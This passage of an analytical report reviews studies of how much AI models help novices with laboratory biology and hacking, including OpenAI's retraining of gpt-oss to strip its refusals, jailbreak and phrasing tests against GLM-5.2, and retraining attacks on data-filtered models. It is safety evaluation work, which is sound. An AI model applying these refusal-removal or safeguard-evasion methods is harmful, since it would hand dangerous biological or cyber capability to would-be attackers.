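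With about 76 people in each group and 6.6 percent succeeding unaided, the trial would have had an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the true success rate with models were roughly 22 percent, or about 17 successes out of 77. That is more than three times the unaided rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial would have had a 73 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 17 percent, and a 36 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 12 percent. So even if models had nearly doubled the number of beginners who could do this work, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

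The result rules out somewhat more than the power calculation suggests, because the group with models did slightly worse. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points for the difference and from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. This is good evidence against a tripling of the success rate, but it is still consistent with about 70 extra successes per thousand people. Active Site acknowledged that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people with models had finished, their rate would have been 7.8 percent, higher than the rate in the group without models.

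In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. These opinions give a rough scale for how much uplift would be alarming. The original trial makes a fivefold effect very unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but it cannot distinguish between no effect and a doubling.

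The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in others, because they could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and they had only eight weeks, when a determined attacker could keep trying for longer.

### Much larger gains on screen

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They gave beginners eight sets of difficult biosecurity tasks, with or without access to models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

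Participants had 90 minutes for each question in four of the sets, four to six hours for each task in three others, and up to 13 hours for a virology design exercise.

Overall, people with models were right a little over 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues described this as "4.16× more accurate", and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeated the figure. But 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a right answer, which were about 1 to 5 with models and about 1 to 19 with only the internet. Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high with models. That is still a large effect, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) excludes a small one.

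On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed laboratory experiments, beginners scored 5 percent without models and 28 percent with them. Expert virologists using the internet scored 22 percent. On a similar test about human pathogens, beginners scored 10 percent without models and 41 percent with them, while experts scored 31 percent. Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the beginners had up to 90, so the extra time may explain part of the beginners' lead.

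The study also had few participants for its number of questions. Ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, did all the multiple-choice and short-answer work over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions, but ten people are too few to represent beginners in general. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer tasks, usually one each.

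Models helped on every task set except the virology design exercise. On that exercise, people with models scored 53 percent and people without them scored 58 percent, which is not a significant difference. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the exercise a test of reading rather than of finding the right information. If so, much of the models' help on the other task sets was in finding the right source.

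### A pilot at Los Alamos

In a third, very small study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. Over three days, each tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, a closed model, and five had only the internet.

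On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed that the product was present for three people with o1 and two without. Even the largest gap, on the first attempt, is weak evidence that o1 helped. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

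The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to narrow any difference between the groups. They concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift, because most people could eventually do it with the internet alone. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, because almost nobody completed its core tasks. A trial is most informative when the unaided success rate is between these extremes, but researchers cannot easily predict that rate before they have watched many beginners attempt the tasks.

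### Why the gains shrink at the bench

The laboratory and computer studies do not contradict each other, because they used different tasks and different people, and the Active Site estimate is uncertain enough to include a doubling. There is also good reason to expect a model to help more with a test question than with an experiment. Someone answering a question on screen can simply copy the model's answer, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the work it describes.

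Some of that work depends on hands-on skill, which is hard to convey in text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a technique. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

Lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation. Keeping cells alive takes careful technique that people usually learn from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find it hard, yet 55 percent of the internet group succeeded. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, a problem a knowledgeable adviser should be able to solve, but more than 80 percent of both groups failed at it.

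Part of the reason, seen in the chat logs, is that the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to ask for the correct ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the same logs, also found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Newer models do better. In one comparison in the paper, a mid-2025 model chose the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right.

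Beginners have difficulty noticing such errors. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants who used models and said they were completely certain of their answers were right only about 45 percent of the time. On computer-based tasks, participants who deferred more to the model still tended to do better. Models working alone often outperformed the people using them, and on one molecular biology test they scored 49 percent, while beginners with models scored 25 percent. Deferring to the model is harmful, however, when it is wrong and the mistake takes days of laboratory work to discover.

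Beginners may also ask poor questions. Forty percent of the Active Site participants with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of sick-looking cells might have led to better advice than a description of them. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a member of the trial team warned that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. People may need months to learn to use a new model well, so a trial could understate what they will eventually do with it. The data give this only limited support, since the participants who used models most, or uploaded the most images, were not significantly more likely to keep their cells alive.

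SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The cell results support this view, because many beginners acquired a supposedly difficult skill within weeks. However, the overall completion rate is evidence against it, since about 94 percent of participants did not complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully stocked laboratory and no need to hide what they were doing.

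### Applying the results to open weights

The Active Site and Los Alamos studies used only closed models, and the leading models in Zhang and colleagues' study were also closed. Safeguards probably did little to limit participants. Active Site's models had no safety classifiers, and about 90 percent of the participants who had models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The results should therefore be a reasonable guide to the uplift from an equally capable open-weight model with its refusals removed.

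The leading open-weight models of 2026, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, are the obvious candidates to match o3 and Claude Opus 4 in biology. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on hacking tests also applied to biology, open-weight models would have caught up with those two by about the end of 2025. But the lag in biology may be different, and a later release date does not prove that a model knows more virology. Showing that the open and closed models match would require similar scores on the same biology tests.

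Even if an open-weight model scored as well as the models used in the Active Site trial, it might not give beginners the same help. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet access to o3 and rival models did not measurably help beginners complete the Active Site workflow. Active Site's participants also had polished products from three companies, could compare their answers, and could show them photographs. A person running one open-weight model at home might have weaker supporting software and no other model to compare answers with.

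Other differences would make an open-weight model more useful than the trial suggests. Users can fine-tune it on biology, and today's open-weight models may be better than the closed models of mid-2025. If the newest ones no longer make the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, beginners using them could do better at assembling DNA, where models gave no measurable advantage in 2025. The trial is best treated as an estimate for open-weight models about as capable as o3, not as an upper limit for those available now.

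Large trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. The METR commentary puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and says that a team of four took more than a year to set it up and run it. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The commentary proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on cheaper tests in between. This would work for closed models, because a developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial later uncovers a danger. The commentary notes that it would not work for releases that cannot be reversed, which include every release of open weights. Trials of closed models could give early warning about open ones, but only if the results come quickly. Active Site published its results six months after the last laboratory session, about as long as the lag that AISI measured for hacking.

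### Beginners or trained people

Some critics think that trials of beginners study the wrong group. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a model should become dangerously useful to biologists before it does to beginners. By the time beginners succeed in a trial, trained people may have had that help for years. Past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a US Army biodefence researcher. In OpenAI's 2024 planning trial, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, which fits this view, but only the biologists had a version that did not refuse.

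The main reply is that there are far more beginners than experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass killing with a pathogen if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Willing beginners would outnumber willing experts by 1,500 to 1, so if each beginner were 1,500 times less likely to succeed, the two groups would produce the same number of successful attacks. This assumes that willingness and persistence are equally common in both groups, which nobody has measured. A beginner's chance of completing a whole attack could also be much less than a 1,500th of an expert's.

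Experts may also have less to gain from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that specialists mostly get speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while people from neighbouring fields, such as a chemist or a biology graduate who lacks one or two techniques, can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. This middle group deserves more attention because it is much larger than the pool of virologists and can judge a model's answers better than complete beginners can. In the Active Site trial, people with more biology experience did not gain noticeably more from models when keeping cells alive, but everyone in the trial was nearly a beginner, so it could hardly have shown an effect of experience.

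Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with trained people. According to the METR commentary, such a trial would be harder to run than one with beginners because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work would need stricter oversight. Experts also differ so much from one another that comparing two small groups would reveal little. One solution would be to have each expert do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, in random order.

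## Open-weight models retrained for harm

Trials with closed models are relevant to open-weight models only if some open-weight model is about as capable in biology. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, probably was. The released model scored about 0 percent on a set of long questions about the stages of a biological attack because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and gave it more training in biology, it scored higher than human experts.

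Developers had usually judged the danger of an open-weight release by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. Their paper describes how OpenAI tried to build such a version of gpt-oss before releasing the model.

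A worst-case test has to remove the model's refusals, train it on relevant material, give it tools such as a web browser, and let it make repeated attempts. It also has to compare the model's scores with those of experts on the same questions, to judge how good the answers are, and with those of other open-weight models, to judge what the new release would add. Comparison with a closed model whose danger the developer has already assessed helps show how dangerous the new model is.

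### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss

OpenAI imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, it retrained gpt-oss using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In the first stage, it rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

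OpenAI then made two specialised versions, one for biology and one for hacking, and published neither. It trained the biology version to use a web browser while answering questions from public and internal collections, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag tasks with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

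The open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The closed model was o3, which OpenAI had placed below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent.

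### Biology scores

| Test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss and experts | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of an attack | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 42% (median), 54% (high baseline) | Below both | Below |
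| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much, and the model card, which reports results for a slightly different version of gpt-oss, has o3 first on that test too. Retrained gpt-oss was strong on questions that require knowledge and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed.

SecureBio ran four further tests, including the text-only questions from its Virology Capabilities Test. On average, retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser. Since o3 was one of the models available to the beginners in the Active Site trial, someone with retrained gpt-oss might get roughly the help they got. Unlike o3, however, gpt-oss handles only text and cannot examine a photograph of sick cells.

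Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and adding the browser, which are also the cheapest steps. Outside developers had removed Llama 2's refusals for about $200. An attacker with much less money than the one OpenAI imagined could therefore get most of the improvement. OpenAI also had many copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer, but this extra computing did not raise scores.

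Epoch AI, a research group, notes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the test based on published procedures relies on artificial errors, and that a real attacker could look up the correct version. One of OpenAI's reviewers wanted to drop this test for a similar reason. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests did not, but also added the test with unpublished procedures that experts had written down from their own laboratory work.

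### Hacking scores

Retraining made much less difference to hacking ability. On capture-the-flag tasks of professional difficulty, the retrained model's small improvement was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3. The scoring rule was generous, crediting a model with a task if any of 12 attempts succeeded.

OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges. No model completed any of them unaided. The paper implies that hints produced some successes, while the model card reports none even with hints.

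Refusals had never limited gpt-oss's performance in these tests, so removing them did not improve it. The retrained model could also use a browser, but it did not try to in 74 percent of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Training on a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix these weaknesses in a model that had already been trained extensively on long tasks.

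OpenAI tried three other methods, including training on an earlier model's successful solutions, and none added more than four points. Repeated attempts at each task might help more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of the professional tasks. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but on a live network the failures would probably attract attention.

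The hacking result is now mainly of historical interest. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, is far better at hacking than gpt-oss and about as good as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 from February 2026, by the US government's measurements.

### Was it safe to release?

OpenAI argued that retrained gpt-oss was below the High level because it was generally less capable than o3, which was itself below that level. It also argued that other open-weight models were already nearly as good at biology, so releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what open-weight models could do.

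The first part depends on how far below the High level o3 was. Nineteen days before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The gap between a model OpenAI considered safe to publish permanently and one it thought needed its strongest safeguards was evidently not large.

Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, which suggests that its test overstated what most of them would achieve. But the test may not have found the worst case, because the training data were limited, the harness was simple, and the company did not try putting back the hazardous documents that it had filtered out before training. The weights will also stay available as harnesses and training methods improve, so an estimate from August 2025 cannot be a permanent upper limit.

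OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the open-weight models it was compared with, which made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Even so, the retrained model was only comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than R1-0528 on published procedures, and indistinguishable from all three rivals on the long questions. On the unpublished procedures, however, gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open-weight models even before retraining. No model could have found the answers to that test online, so the result deserves more weight than OpenAI's summary gave it.

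### Judging releases one at a time

The second part of OpenAI's argument, that another open model is already about as capable, has a flaw that better measurements would not fix. That claim can be true of every release in a series even as publicly available models go from harmless to dangerous (the "boiling frog" problem).

The reasoning can also fail without any gradual increase. Suppose three developers are about to publish equally capable models, any one of which would raise a beginner's chance of success by 4 percentage points. A beginner needs only one model, so the three together also add 4 points. But each developer, expecting the other two to publish, can correctly calculate that its own release adds nothing, so the three contributions sum to zero instead of 4 points.

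When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, it compared the model mainly with R1-0528, which retrained gpt-oss generally beat. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the tests, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It then found that these models were advanced enough that gpt-oss did not significantly move the frontier. The case for releasing gpt-oss became stronger because two other companies had released their models first, even though gpt-oss was no less capable than before.

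The reply is that a developer controls only its own release. On this view, if an equally capable model is already on thousands of private disks, withholding another protects nobody and deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of a useful tool. It therefore makes no sense to hold the last developer responsible for what the earlier ones did.

That is a good defence of releasing a truly equivalent model, but matching test scores do not prove equivalence. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes. A model that matches other models' scores but is much easier to run could give far more people the same ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the models differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, or in how often they invent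 facts.

They also acknowledge the problem with a series of releases, and recommend weighing absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The High level is an absolute standard because it doesn't change as other companies publish models. But it binds only OpenAI, so once another developer publishes a model above that level, OpenAI could argue that its own restraint no longer protects anyone. Preventing this would require a limit that applied to every developer capable of crossing it.

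### Biology scores of newer open-weight models

Closed models have improved steadily on the Virology Capabilities Test, the most useful public benchmark. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent in early 2025, about twice the average for expert virologists. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61 percent for OpenAI's newest model, with its biological filters off and any refused questions excluded.

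The public record is thinner for open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a broad set of tests on GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives no score for the Virology Capabilities Test or any other test of hazardous biological knowledge. CAISI used its biology questions to measure whether the model answered and in how much detail, and did not check whether the answers were right. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers models from nine companies, publishes virology scores.

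Other results suggest that current open-weight models answer science questions considerably more accurately than gpt-oss did. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 90.4 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. OpenAI had reported 80.1 percent for gpt-oss-120b without tools. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 percent in CAISI's tests, so GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading open and closed models. The benchmark doesn't cover laboratory troubleshooting, so a model could score well on it and still be of little help to someone trying to work out why their cell cultures are dying.

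The Next Web reported that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 more directly and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models' lag in general capabilities at around four months. If virology follows the same pattern, today's best open-weight models are well past o3. The gpt-oss tests support this, because a retrained open-weight model roughly matched o3 less than four months after o3's release.

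### How often the models refuse

BioTIER is SecureBio's test of whether models refuse the right biology questions. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. SecureBio ran the test on 52 models from ten major developers. The share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from less than a tenth to almost all, depending on the model, and the best open-weight model refused less than half. Almost every model answered almost all the harmless prompts.

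CAISI found a similar difference between Chinese and US models. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models, which were all closed. The other Chinese models in the comparison, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, answered them even more often.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how CAISI phrased them. It refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). It refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit but stated no malicious purpose.

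In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete the test. Together with CAISI's findings, this suggests that GLM-5.2's refusals mostly stop people who announce bad intentions.

Refusal rates provide some information about casual misuse but very little about determined attackers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as an attacker would, but left the trained refusals in place. It therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

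Closed models' safeguards can change after release. During three months of BioTIER testing, Google added checks to its service and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. Testing before release can also catch failures. With its biological filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of requests in one test of hazardous requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused them all. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to allow time for such tests and repairs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

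### Removing dangerous material before training

Filtering the training data leaves a model with less harmful knowledge that users can extract once its refusals are gone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this by AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, which used knowledge related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on either ordinary or filtered data.

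Their filter first searched each document for terms common in a collection of about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two such terms and were kept without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the data. In a gentler version, used for the last stage of training, a second program read the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

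The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two formats of a biology test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then retrained the models on the kind of text they had removed, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments), whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to break some of those earlier safeguards, but it did not affect the filtered models.

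This resistance is strong compared with earlier methods, but not against a serious attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost perhaps $100 to $150 to rent. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend about ten thousand times as much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run many thousands, and suggest that the real obstacle would be finding good training material. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

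The researchers also confirmed that a user can supply the missing information, since the filtered models did well on the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood supplied passages and retraining together. They note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much, although a model could still help by explaining the passage or applying it to a particular problem.

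It is also uncertain how well the method would work on a frontier model. The experimental models were small, could not hold a conversation, and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. The biology test was also undemanding. Epoch AI describes it as a test of textbook-like knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 percent on the original version, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology it still knew, but these experiments could not show whether it would.

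OpenAI's results with gpt-oss look less encouraging, but the company tested something different. It roughly halved the data from several biology collections, then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Half a collection may still contain most of its facts, so this result shows that reducing the data in this way is not enough. OpenAI also filtered out especially hazardous material, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of that filtering.

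Filtering training data works better for withholding knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain to produce it, perhaps because being abusive takes no specialised knowledge. Filtering also comes too late for models developers have already published.

Some developers of open-weight biological design models, which work with genetic sequences or proteins, have also filtered their training data. The research organisation GovAI warns in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that language models can help people undo such safeguards. Testing a language model only with biology questions would not measure this kind of help.

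## Capture-the-flag and other short hacking tasks

Researchers can test hacking more directly than biology. A model can safely attempt a whole hacking task on an isolated computer, and a program can check whether it succeeded. Capture-the-flag tasks are the most common test of this kind.

### How a capture-the-flag task works

In a capture-the-flag task, contestants score points by finding and submitting a hidden string called a flag. A very easy task might provide a file containing the text "iodj{khoor}" and a hint about Julius Caesar, who is said to have disguised messages by replacing each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. Moving each letter back three places gives "flag{hello}". In harder tasks, contestants have to exploit a flaw in a program or website to reach the flag.

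*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes contests ranging from school level, where tasks involve well-known security flaws and few steps, to the expert contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. The tasks include breaking codes, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

The percentage of tasks a model solves depends heavily on how many attempts it gets and how testers score them. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its average success rate is 20 percent however many attempts it gets, but its chance of at least one success is 67 percent in 5 attempts and 93 percent in 12. OpenAI counted a task as solved if any of gpt-oss's 12 attempts succeeded, whereas AISI gives each model five attempts and reports the average success rate, so their scores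 are not comparable.

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use, which determines how long it can keep working. AISI allows 2.5 million per attempt. CAISI allows one million "weighted" tokens, which it calculates like this:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The low weight on total input matters because a model rereads much of the same material at every step of a long task. A run with 400,000 tokens of output, one million of unique input and 18.5 million of total input would just reach CAISI's "one million" limit, so the limit can allow a lot of work.

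Scores also depend on the harness. Tang and colleagues ran four harnesses with three of Anthropic's closed Claude models on the same 17 new tasks. The best harnesses let the model plan over a long period and work interactively with its tools, while models given a restricted set of tools stopped making progress early. Testing with a poor harness can therefore underestimate a strong model's ability. The weaker models scored about equally badly with every harness, so a better harness may not help a weak model.

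### Early results with open-weight models

In 2024 Fang and colleagues asked language models to exploit a set of published software flaws. GPT-4 exploited some of them, and the open models exploited none. Other researchers could not easily check these results, because Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts and test set on ethical grounds. One critic, Rohlf, argued that GPT-4 might have been applying exploits that were already public.

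Open-weight models improved quickly over the next year. In late 2025, CAISI published scores on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, and on CVE-Bench, which uses publicly disclosed flaws in real software.

| Percentage of tasks solved | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 40.0 | 36.7 |
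| gpt-oss | Open | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.5 | 65.6 |

DeepSeek updated R1 four months after releasing it, and the new version, R1-0528, scored more than twice as high on Cybench. The table also shows how much the choice of test can affect a comparison. gpt-oss beat Opus 4 on Cybench less than three months after Opus 4 came out, but Kimi K2 Thinking, released more than five months after Opus 4, was still 16 points behind it on CVE-Bench.

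### Meta's study of volunteers

These scores measure models working alone. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few studies of how much an open-weight model helps people hack. Meta tested Llama 3 405B with 62 of its employees shortly before releasing the model. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise.

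Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack without a language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama. They could use the internet both times, according to Meta's main paper on the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Wan and colleagues divided the attacks into phases, such as identifying a flaw and exploiting it, and recorded how many phases the volunteers completed and how long they took.

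With Llama, novices completed 22 percent more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases and took just under two minutes less. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of either attack.

Llama may have helped little with the hardest phases. Meta also had Llama 3 70B and 405B attack a simulated Windows server on their own, and in 85 runs every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. One of the experienced volunteers said the model was good at evaluating next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try.

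The study could also have missed a real benefit. Success varied so much from person to person that the study could detect only a large effect, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. If novices completed an average of one phase unaided, a gain of 22 percent would be about one additional phase for every five people. That would be modest but useful help, and the study could not distinguish it from chance.

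Everyone also worked without the model first, so the second hour measured the effects of both practice and Llama. Practice would make the model look more helpful than it was, but other problems would make it look less helpful. Some volunteers had less time in the second hour because it ran into their meetings, and some waited for long answers to finish so that the observers would have a complete record. One answer took 37 seconds, and thirty like it would use up almost a third of the hour. Meta could have separated the effect of practice from the model's effect by having a randomly chosen half of the volunteers use Llama first.

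The study is reasonable evidence that an open-weight model from mid-2024, used as a chatbot, did not turn novices into competent hackers within an hour. It did not test a harness that lets the model run commands itself, which is how people now use models for hacking.

### Newer studies of people

No newer published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to hack with or without a model. The closest study, by Tang and colleagues, describes a 24-hour university contest in which 41 of the 95 contestants used an assistant that offered both open-weight and commercial models. The researchers did not assign anyone to work without the assistant, so the study cannot measure uplift.

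Tang and colleagues read 2,299 chat messages and concluded that vague prompts and missing context often held contestants back more than the models' reasoning did. Experts gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results. Many novices kept asking for new answers until one worked, although some used the assistant to learn what they needed and solved tasks they could not otherwise have attempted.

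Models working alone avoided this problem. The best combination of harness and Claude model scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 in usage fees. People who only chat with a model may therefore achieve much less than the same model can on its own.

Someone who could not solve any short hacking tasks alone can have a capable model attempt them, whereas a beginner in laboratory biology has to carry out the model's advice by hand. The model's own success rate is therefore a fair estimate of that person's uplift on similar hacking tasks. An expert who could have solved the tasks anyway mainly saves time.

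A second study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), compared an AI-assisted novice with people who had attempted a national hacking challenge. It found signs that the AI sped up the novice's progress, but one learner's experience is not enough to estimate uplift.

### AISI's 70 tasks

In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty.

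| Level | Tasks | Who could typically solve them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | Someone with a technical background but little security experience |
| Apprentice | 25 | Someone with 1 to 3 years in security |
| Practitioner | 19 | Someone with 3 to 10 years |
| Expert | 8 | Someone with more than 10 years |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. This held at all four levels, but the evidence is weak at the highest level, where a single task changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

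AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a higher limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

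| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

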